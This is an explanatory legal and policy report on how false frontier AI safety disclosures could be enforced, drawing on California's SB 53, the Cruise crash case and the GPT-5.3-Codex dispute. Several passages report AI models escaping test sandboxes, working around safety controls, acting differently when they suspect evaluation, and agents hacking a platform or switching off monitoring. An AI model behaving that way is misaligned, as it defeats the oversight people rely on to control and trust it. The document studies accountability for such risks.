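# Enforcing the accuracy of frontier AI safety disclosures, and whether regulators can require measurable safety metrics

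## What AI developers disclose and what makes a disclosure unlawful

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. California's law sets the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies publish test results, risk assessments, and plans for what they will do if a model can help someone build a biological weapon. A safety disclosure is any such statement a developer makes about the dangers of its models, whether to the public or to an authority.

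Until recently, AI developers disclosed safety information voluntarily, but the law now requires some of it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, Illinois passed a similar law in 2026, and the European Union has its own rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach behind SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, then having public bodies check their claims. The law does not set how safe a model has to be. This approach depends on someone being able to show that a false statement about a model's safety is false, which is often difficult because there is no agreed way to measure much of what matters in AI safety.

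### The documents and their readers

The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a developer sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk. California defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have to publish a framework, and that they must keep the commitments they make in it.

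Developers publish a transparency report with each new model, and most include it in a system card, a longer account of the model's tests, limits and safeguards. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. System cards go well beyond that minimum. The one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one Anthropic model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long.

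Other disclosures never reach the public. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that California, New York and Illinois all require developers to submit summaries, normally every quarter, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. In California, developers send these summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, and the act exempts them from the state's public-records law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

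Developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York and Illinois set 72 hours as the ordinary limit. California's list of reportable incidents is short. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. Deception counts if a model uses it to subvert its developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. A loss of control that hurts nobody and involves no such deception seems to fall outside the list. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines by type of harm, with two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

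Companies also make disclosures to investors and customers. Anthropic's registration statement for its planned stock market listing is 335 pages long, and nearly a third of it deals with risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Launch announcements, interviews and blog posts are even less formal, and nobody outside the company has to see them before they appear.

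A developer may redact parts of the documents it publishes under SB 53, for instance to protect trade secrets or security. It must keep the full versions for five years, so an investigator could compare them with the published ones.

### Four kinds of claim

These documents mix measured results, process claims, judgements and promises, and the evidence needed to prove a claim false depends on which kind it is.

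A measured result reports what happened in a test. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), most of which the model could solve only by getting out. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If such a number were false, the test logs or an outsider's rerun of the same scenarios could reveal it. But an accurate number can also mislead. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic disclosed that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Without that disclosure, the 3.1% figure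 would have seemed much more informative than it was.

A process claim describes what the company does, such as "We monitor all test runs." One unmonitored run makes that claim false, and nobody has to measure how safe the model is. Real claims are a little less absolute. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Monitoring logs, staff messages and the company's own admissions can provide evidence against such a claim. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state also says the company admitted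 losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on any of this, and OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

Judgements are harder to prove false than statements of fact. In its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 "falls short of the CB-2 threshold", the point at which a model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Even a later disaster might not prove this judgement false, since a company can be honestly wrong. An enforcer would do better to show that the people who signed off did not believe it, that a factual claim it relied on was untrue, or that the company left out a result that weighed against it.

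The difficulty gets worse when nobody has said which result would have changed the verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's later decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either, but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a series of similarly qualitative claims, describing one danger as "unlikely", another as "low" and a third as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These words are informative, but they give an enforcer very little to test.

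Some disclosures are promises about future conduct. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling catastrophic risks, commits the company to evaluating its models regularly against risk thresholds and publishing the findings. If Anthropic stopped next year, that would not make the promise false today. Under ordinary fraud law, an enforcer would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, which usually takes internal documents. California's SB 53 removes the need to prove that intent, because a large developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework. This rule may not cover a commitment that appears only in the scaling policy, because Anthropic names a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, as the one that meets California's requirements.

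One passage can combine several kinds of claim. Anthropic reported in the same system card that Mythos 5.1 had sometimes worked around safety controls in internal use, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that it did so to finish the user's task, not to pursue any goal of its own. The percentage is a measurement, the statement about goals is a judgement, and the word "monitored" relies on a process claim about how much use the company monitored. An enforcer would need different evidence to check each claim.

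### What an enforcer has to prove

The laws differ, but a case under any of them requires roughly the same elements. The company must have made the statement, which is easy to prove for a published system card and harder for something an executive told an official by phone. The statement must have been false or misleading at the time. A statement can be misleading because of what it omits, even if every word is accurate. The statement must also be material, meaning important enough to affect the decision of a reasonable investor, consumer or official, depending on the audience. Puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, isn't material, so a statement like "We take safety seriously" will almost never support a case.

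The laws differ most on the speaker's state of mind. Fraud law requires scienter, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. Consumer-protection law mostly does not require it. SB 53 falls in between, since it exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless developer can still be liable. Private plaintiffs have to prove more. For example, an investor who sues for fraud must also show reliance on the statement and a loss that it caused.

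The same document is often the best evidence both that a statement was false and that the company knew it was false. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, point out that the new laws make companies describe the same systems to several audiences, in detail and on a schedule, and that a mismatch between two of these descriptions can help prove both falsity and knowledge. Suppose a developer sends the state a summary of three episodes in which its agents switched off their monitoring, and in the same month tells customers that its agents work under constant supervision. The summary shows that the statement to customers was false and that the company knew it.

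The table lists the main legal routes in the United States. The New York and Illinois figures come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Florida figure is what the state's attorney general is seeking in a suit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

| Route | Who can sue | State of mind | Penalty |
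|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws (SB 53 and its counterparts) | State attorney general | No proof of intent, but good-faith exceptions apply | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois: up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| False statements to federal authorities (Title 18, section 1001) | US Department of Justice, as a crime | Knowing and willful | Up to five years in prison for a person in the ordinary case; fines, generally up to $500,000 for a company |
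| Consumer protection (Federal Trade Commission Act and state laws) | Federal Trade Commission; state attorneys general; in California also local prosecutors and people who lost money or property | Usually none; for Florida's penalty, the company knew or should have known | Court orders and repayment; California up to $2,500 per violation, Florida up to $10,000 |
| Securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | Securities and Exchange Commission; investors who bought or sold | Scienter | Damages, civil penalties, surrender of profits |
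| False registration statement (Securities Act, section 11) | Investors who bought the shares it covers | None for the issuing company | Investors' losses, up to the offering price |

The federal false-statement law has the harshest penalty and perhaps the narrowest reach. It covers matters within the jurisdiction of the federal government, so it would apply to a lie told to a federal agency testing a model, but ordinarily not to a false system card on a company's website or a false summary sent to a California office.

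Consumer protection law reaches much further, and it is what attorneys general have used against OpenAI. California's suit relies on a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, as Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reported. The penalty for each violation looks small, but a court may count many violations, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

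Securities law involves the largest sums. CBS News reported that investors expect Anthropic to be worth more than $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price after bad safety news would cost shareholders $10 billion, 10,000 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of California's SB 53.

### Turning a claim into a measurement

A safety metric has a quantity, a test procedure and a threshold. The quantity and procedure must be definite enough that two competent testers would get about the same answer. The threshold is the value at which a duty begins. To show what each part does, we can add them one at a time to an invented claim, "Our model is safe against misuse." Real claims are similar. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to guard against misuse".

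As written, the invented sentence is close to puffery because it claims safety without specifying against whom, against what kinds of attempts, or how often. If an enforcer found one successful misuse, the developer would answer that it had never promised perfection.

Including a number improves a disclosure because it makes a specific claim that could be false, such as "Our model gives usable help in 0.4% of attempts to get instructions for a biological weapon." But the company still decides what counts as an attempt and as usable help. If a tester with cleverer prompts gets 6%, that doesn't show the company's figure is false, because the tester and the company measured different things.

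The procedure closes that gap. Suppose an outside laboratory put 2,000 requests from a sealed set to the version on sale, each wrapped in a published jailbreak (a prompt built to get around safeguards), and two biologists graded every answer against a written rubric. Any competent tester with access to the set can repeat this and should get a similar figure. An exact match is unlikely because 0.4% of 2,000 is only eight answers, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 0.2% to 0.8%. A repeat that found 0.6% would therefore prove nothing against the company, though a result of 5% would need explaining.

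The last element is a threshold, such as "We do not release a model that scores above 1%." If a developer measures 3% and releases the model anyway, it has broken its own commitment or, if a regulator set the limit, the law. This can be established without agreeing on what "safe" means.

A disclosure that each attack attempt has a 0.4% chance of success can be true, precise and checkable without establishing that the model is safe. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 1,000 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.996^1000, or about 98%. A metric makes it possible to determine whether the company told the truth about what it measured, but no false-statement law can answer the scientific question of whether that was the right thing to measure.

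SB 53 goes only part of the way towards requiring metrics. Large developers must describe the thresholds they use for dangerous capabilities, but each developer picks its own, and the act prescribes no test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), whose principles the law draws on, gave a reason for caution, a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation", and advised policymakers to keep the ability to replace a metric entirely as well as adjust its value.

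Legal advice favours vague disclosures. Pao and colleagues tell companies that plain, nontechnical language is safer in public statements because a court is less likely to compare it with a statutory or industry definition. That is sensible advice for a client, but it means that a developer who publishes a number and the test behind it takes on more legal risk than a competitor who describes its safety only in general terms.

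## The Cruise robotaxi crash: a defined safety term and a false report

A lawsuit over driverless taxis gives companies a reason to follow that advice. Investors accused General Motors (GM) and Cruise, its robotaxi subsidiary, of overstating what Cruise's cars could do. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed their claim about the phrase "fully driverless" but let them pursue one about "Level 4", a category that an engineering society had defined. The crash behind the suit also led to a criminal charge, because Cruise left a required fact out of a federal form.

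### What Cruise told the press and its regulators

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misread the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to reconstruct what Cruise did next. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff, but no regulators, for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident, and executives spent the night trying to correct them. Shortly after midnight, communications staff who did not yet know about the dragging drafted a talking point that the car "came to a complete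 stop immediately after impacting" the pedestrian. An engineer described the dragging on an internal channel at 3:45 a.m., and more than 100 employees knew about it before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise still kept giving reporters the same account, with a video that ended before the dragging.

Officials received more information, but not all of them received the same amount. Cruise's staff planned to play them the full 45-second video and answer any questions. At the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, the presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never restarted it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) maintains that the footage it saw ended with the car's first stop. Several Cruise employees remember playing the DMV the whole video over a bad connection, and a forensic search of the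 presenter's computer did not resolve the disagreement. Either way, nobody from Cruise told the DMV in words that the car had dragged a woman. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the video play properly and immediately asked whether the car had moved with her underneath.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, calling the cars an unreasonable risk to public safety. Two weeks later Cruise recalled its fleet.

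### The investors' suit

The suit, *Shamoon v. GM*, relies on Rule 10b-5, the securities-fraud rule. Plaintiffs must allege a material misstatement or omission, scienter, a connection with the purchase or sale of a security, reliance, economic loss and loss causation. Judge Shalina Kumar's opinion, listed on FindLaw as *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, decided only whether the complaint's allegations, if true, would establish those elements. Even at that stage, a 1995 statute requires securities plaintiffs to explain why each statement was false and to plead facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, one at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

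Few people doubted that Cruise's technology mattered to GM's shareholders, since the unit's $30 billion valuation was more than half of GM's market value. The parties fought mainly over falsity, scienter and loss causation. The outcome depended heavily on what the judge could compare each statement with.

| Statement | Basis for comparison | Outcome in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Fully driverless" | The companies' own usage | Dismissed |
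| "The human out of the loop" | Ordinary English | Plausibly false, but dismissed for lack of scienter |
| "Level 4" | The engineering society's definition | Survived against Cruise and two of its executives |
| "Safer than a human driver" | None, since the investors gave no figures for human drivers | Dismissed |
| The car stopped after the impact | The facts of the crash | Survived against Cruise and its chief executive |

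The investors read "fully driverless" to mean that the cars needed no human help. They alleged that Cruise employed about 1.5 workers per vehicle, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kumar accepted those figures for the purpose of the motion but still dismissed the claim. GM's executives had repeatedly explained that the phrase meant there was no driver in the car, and the statement was true in that sense. Cruise had also publicly disclosed that it used remote operators.

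"Level 4" comes from a taxonomy published by SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. Within the conditions it was designed for, a Level 4 system must perform the entire "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, braking and responding to events. If it can't continue reliably, it must also perform the "fallback", which means bringing the car to a stable stop in a way that reduces the risk of a crash.

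The complaint alleged failures on both counts. Cars stalled in traffic and blocked emergency vehicles until staff retrieved them, which suggested that the fallback often did not work. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had also admitted after the crash that remote workers assisted the cars 2–4% of the time. The defendants did not dispute that a car fails Level 4 if a remote operator performs any part of the driving task, so the parties did not have to argue about whether 2% was too much. Remote help was compatible with "fully driverless" as GM used the phrase, but it made the "Level 4" claim plausibly false.

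Level 4 is still far from a safety metric. SAE provides no test to verify a car's level, which it treats as a statement of what the manufacturer designed the system to do. Cruise could argue at trial that its design met the definition even if its cars sometimes fell short. Kumar left open whether particular stops in traffic were failed fallbacks or proper ones, because the taxonomy allows a car to stop in its lane in some circumstances. The definition was precise enough for the claim to survive a motion to dismiss, but two competent engineers might still disagree about whether Cruise's cars met it.

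"Safer than a human driver" sounds more measurable, and the investors calculated that if all American drivers crashed as often as Cruise's cars, they would hit children more than 27 times a day. But the complaint didn't give the rate at which human drivers hit children, and Kumar refused to guess it.

#### What each executive knew

An outside definition can help prove that a statement was false, but not that the speaker knew it was. GM's finance chief told investors "We're full Level 4", and the claim against him failed because nothing in the complaint suggested that he had seen the data on remote operators. The claim against Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, failed for the same reason, even though she chaired Cruise's board and received quarterly updates on the technology.

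According to the complaint, however, Vogt and Gil West, Cruise's operations chief, received monthly reports that included statistics on remote interventions, and had briefings on the most serious safety risks. A former employee said Vogt got a call almost every night about a car that staff had to retrieve. Kumar thought it would be "naïve" to attribute Vogt's statements to optimism. She contrasted the case with one against Tesla, in which investors had not identified any document from which Elon Musk would have learned that the company's software couldn't do what he said.

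This gives executives a reason to avoid learning about safety problems. An AI company's chief executive who reads a weekly log of monitoring failures is easier to sue than one who never asks for it. Fraud law limits this incentive because ignoring obvious red flags can amount to recklessness, but the dismissal of the claims against Barra suggests that an executive's general attention to a technology is not enough to show recklessness.

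#### Where the government records mattered

The finding that the "Level 4" statements were false rested mainly on SAE's text, former employees' accounts and Vogt's admission, and very little on government records. The state's rules even helped the defendants on the phrase "fully driverless", because they provided for remote operators.

Cruise's dealings with regulators mattered much more to the claim about the accident. According to the complaint, Cruise showed some officials the dragging, withheld the full video from others, and told the public only when the DMV suspended its permit. Kumar saw no legitimate reason for this conduct. Quinn Emanuel's investigation linked it to Vogt, who had told staff that "nothing would be shared or done" with the media without his approval. Together, these facts supported a strong inference that he and Cruise had meant to hide what happened.

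Official action also helped the investors plead loss causation. On the day of the recall, Cruise disclosed that a similar collision could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and GM's shares fell nearly 3%. Kumar inferred from that rate that the cars would often have failed to perform the fallback properly. That inference looks generous to the investors, because Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, and the disclosed rate implies at most about half a collision over that distance. A judge has to read the facts in the plaintiffs' favour at this stage, but a jury could take the same rate as evidence that the failure was rare.

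#### The case since March 2025

In February 2026, Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives, which concerned statements that Cruise was ready to run a commercial taxi service. Those claims had survived in 2025 only because the defendants challenged them too late. According to Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), a notice by GM's own lawyers, the investors had conceded that each defendant could be liable only for its own statements, and nobody at GM had made these. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) gives the same reason. The dismissal ended the case only for GM's side, and in late May the investors asked Kumar to let them proceed as a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*.

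### The report that left out the dragging

NHTSA requires operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes within a day and to update the report on the tenth day. On its form, the agency asks for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise's first report described the collision but not the dragging. A paralegal wrote it and told Quinn Emanuel that he had not known about the dragging. Company policy required approval from a deputy general counsel, who had discussed the dragging with colleagues that morning, but nobody raised the omission. In the second report, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It did not describe the dragging until the third report, which it filed on November 3 after GM pressed for a fuller account.

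The civil case was simple, because anyone could compare the form's question with Cruise's answer. Cruise paid $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. It also had to report every 90 days on the metrics it used to judge its cars' safety, the threshold for each, and any benchmarks that would lead it to expand or cut back its operations. Cruise had to propose the metrics and agree on the final list with the agency. NHTSA obtained safety metrics from a company without first writing a national standard, but only because Cruise had broken a reporting rule and wanted to settle.

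In the criminal case that followed in November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It paid a $500,000 fine, the usual maximum for a company, under a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if Cruise kept to the agreement's terms for three years. The terms included a safety compliance programme and annual reports.

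That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. The law firm worked for the companies and relied largely on their employees' recollections. But Cruise had good reasons to settle regardless of what its staff had intended, and no jury heard the evidence. The case is a better guide to what prosecutors will charge than to how a court would judge intent.

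The charge follows the wording of 18 U.S.C. 1519, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The statute makes it a crime to falsify a record or document with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the "proper administration" of any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. An individual can face up to 20 years in prison. The statute applies even if the investigation has not yet started. NHTSA opened its formal inquiry into Cruise on October 16, almost two weeks after the first report.

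The broader false-statement law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, covers spoken as well as written statements and does not require an intent to obstruct. It also covers anyone who knowingly and willfully conceals a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". A false statement can be material even if it deceived nobody, as long as it could have influenced the agency. Cruise's first report could therefore be material even though the company had sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before filing it. Likewise, an AI developer that hands over complete test logs could commit an offence if it knowingly attaches a summary that misstates them.

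GM had itself faced a section 1001 charge over faulty ignition switches. In its 2015 agreement with prosecutors, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA and had misled consumers, the U.S. Department of Justice announced. By then GM had acknowledged 15 deaths. The company forfeited $900 million, which the prosecutors' court filing tied to a separate wire fraud charge (U.S. Department of Justice, 2015).

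### When a frontier developer's submission would count

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has tested frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Suppose a developer tells the center that the model being tested is the version customers will get, when its engineers have added safeguards just for the test. No law required the company to take part, so it might argue that it had no duty to the government.

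That argument would probably fail. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed the government to prosecute a man under section 1001 for calling the FBI and falsely reporting that his wife had been kidnapped, though nobody had required him to call. The Court asked whether the false statement concerned an official, authorised function of the agency, and investigating kidnappings clearly was one. Testing AI models would seem to qualify if it is part of the center's assigned work. Courts have not settled how either statute applies to AI testing, but nothing in the text of section 1001 exempts a lie because it was volunteered.

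The developer would have a better defence on materiality, because a body that only tests and advises has less of a decision for a false claim to influence than an agency that can refuse a licence. Prosecutors could answer that the claim affected which tests the center ran and what it told other agencies about the model. A lie about which version was under test would very likely be material, but a slightly inflated score on a minor benchmark might not be.

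Whether participation is voluntary matters far more when a company stays silent. Under section 1001, concealing a fact is generally a crime only if there was a legal duty to disclose it. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court threw out an official's convictions for concealing facts when he asked government lawyers for ethics advice, because choosing to ask did not oblige him to tell them everything. GM, in contrast, had a legal duty to report safety defects. A developer that volunteers nine test results and omits a tenth may therefore commit no crime, unless it claims that the nine are all of its results or the omission makes another of its statements false.

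A testing agency could close much of that gap with a better form. It could ask for every run of a named test, the exact model version, any safeguards that differ from those in the public release, and every time the model escaped its test environment. It could also require a named officer to certify that the answers are complete. If the officer knew of an omitted run, the certificate would be a false statement. The agency would not need to know how dangerous the model was to find an omission, just as NHTSA did not need a definition of safe driving to see that Cruise's report was incomplete. Neither criminal statute would cover honest mistakes, even with the better form.

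### Why the ruling rewards vague language, and where it doesn't

Corporate lawyers noticed how differently Kumar treated "Level 4" and "fully driverless". Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) discusses the ruling under the heading "When Technical Jargon Cuts Against You". A cautious executive could conclude that Cruise should have said "fully driverless" and never mentioned Level 4. AI developers have a stronger temptation to avoid defined terms, because they have few outside definitions to use. They define most of their thresholds themselves, as Anthropic did with CB-2. If a court followed Kumar's approach to "fully driverless", it would read such a term as the developer had consistently explained it, and an investor would have very little to disprove if that explanation was loose.

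However, Law360 (2025) examined nine rulings on motions to dismiss AI-related securities suits and found that these suits were no more likely to survive than average. The sample is small, and the analysis covers claims about AI in general, not just technical ones, but it gives companies no strong reason to fear every precise statement about AI.

The opinion also gives companies reasons to be specific. GM avoided liability for "fully driverless" largely because its executives had explained the phrase and Cruise had disclosed its remote operators. Without that record, the investors' broader reading would have been more plausible. Using plain English did not remove the risk. Dan Ammann, Vogt's predecessor, said that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop", and Kumar found that a reasonable investor could take him literally. Ammann avoided liability because the complaint did not show that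 he knew otherwise. An AI developer that promises "constant oversight" would run a similar risk, while one that says it monitors 95% of internal use and explains how it counts would be safer, provided the figure is true.

Companies also cannot always choose how they describe their products, because a business that needs a permit has to use the regulator's terms. Investors can then hold it to those terms. The claims about Cruise's government permits survived alongside the "Level 4" claims because both sides agreed that the two sets of claims would succeed or fail together. Frontier developers in the United States need no such permit to release a model, so for now they can usually avoid terms that an outsider has defined.

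## California's false-statement rule and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

California does not require frontier developers to use terms set by outsiders either, but it can enforce the terms they set for themselves. SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write. In February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The dispute concerned one row of a table OpenAI had written and a capability OpenAI admitted it could not yet measure well.

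### What the rule prohibits

The rule is in subdivision (e) of the disclosure section reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The rule contains two prohibitions and an exception.

No frontier developer, including those with less than $500 million in revenue, may make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its frontier models, or about how it manages that risk. The rule applies wherever the statement appears, whether in a system card or an interview. The state doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the statement or suffered harm. But the rule covers only catastrophic risk. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would fall outside it, because the harm the claim hides would not normally kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident.

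The other prohibition applies only to large developers and covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. An enforcer can use it without proving how dangerous a model is. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for biological risk, then falsely announces that they tested the latest one. That statement violates the rule even if the model is harmless.

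The exception protects a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The developer would probably have to prove both, since courts usually place the burden of proving an exception on the party that invokes it. The exception protects less when there is an agreed way to measure what the statement describes. A company that records a safeguard failing in 3% of tests but publishes 0.3% will struggle to show that the error was reasonable. Where experts have no agreed test for a property, a court could find a wide range of statements about it reasonable.

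Subdivision (a) separately requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its framework through an honest mistake still violates the law.

Only the attorney general can sue for the act's penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The act does not specify how to count violations. If staff used a model for 60 days without a promised safeguard, a court might find one violation or 60. The penalty clause also covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under the act.

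### The disputed row

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) on February 5. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of two danger levels. According to the card, the model passed the company's thresholds on all three hacking tests. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was at the High level but could not rule it out.

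A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the risks and required safeguards for each capability rated High. For High cybersecurity capability, it requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and the safeguards are meant to stop it from deceiving the company's staff, sabotaging their research or escaping their control.

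The Midas Project read the row to mean that a High rating alone required those safeguards. OpenAI had rated the model High but did not appear to have applied them, and it did not claim that it had. It had monitored staff use of its models for five months, but only after the fact, and OpenAI conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report the framework calls for.

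OpenAI relied on the middle column, which describes a risk that arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A model with both abilities could get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI said that it had recently realised the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no long-range autonomy.

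Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). On the text alone, Calvin has the better argument, because the safeguards column contains conditions, such as "for external deployment", and autonomy is not among them. OpenAI's reading does have some support. The column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and misalignment safeguards would address only the risk in the row that involves autonomy. A second table in the framework also lists a misalignment report as a potential response to long-range autonomy when a model is rated High in any category. That suggests OpenAI had the combination of autonomy and a High rating in mind, though it could equally extend the requirement to models rated High for biology.

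#### An autonomy condition without a test

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company must also be right about the model's capacity for long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the result.

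The other evidence in the card is mixed. Testers at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by the security company Irregular. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world's rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

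OpenAI also applied two different standards of proof. It treated the model as High for hacking ability because it couldn't rule that rating out. But for autonomy, where its tests were weaker, it treated a lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. If it had also asked whether it could rule out autonomy, it would probably have had to apply the safeguards.

### Whether good faith would protect OpenAI

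Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI broke its framework if staff were using the model on a large scale, whether or not the company acted in good faith. If a court adopted that reading, the state could prove most of its case from OpenAI's system card.

OpenAI's statement that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 would be wrong, but the exception might cover it. OpenAI published its interpretation alongside the model, where critics could and did attack it. A company trying to deceive people would more likely have kept quiet. But OpenAI noticed the ambiguity before the release and could have amended the framework first. Internal documents could decide the issue. If early drafts of the framework show that autonomy was always a condition, OpenAI's claim of good faith is strong. The claim would fail if engineers had planned to install the safeguards and managers adopted the new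 reading when the work ran late.

If the court accepted OpenAI's reading instead, the case would depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy. An honest mistake about this would still breach the framework, but the attorney general would have to prove the mistake without an accepted test for autonomy. A false-statement claim would be even weaker, because the spokesperson said only that the model "did not demonstrate" autonomy on substitute tests. That may be true even if the model had it, and the system card disclosed the tests' limits.

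SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. But they are also reluctant to punish a company for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI. In the Cruise case, GM avoided liability for "fully driverless" because it had explained the phrase consistently for years. OpenAI, by contrast, explained its meaning almost ten months after publishing the framework, on the day it needed the narrower reading.

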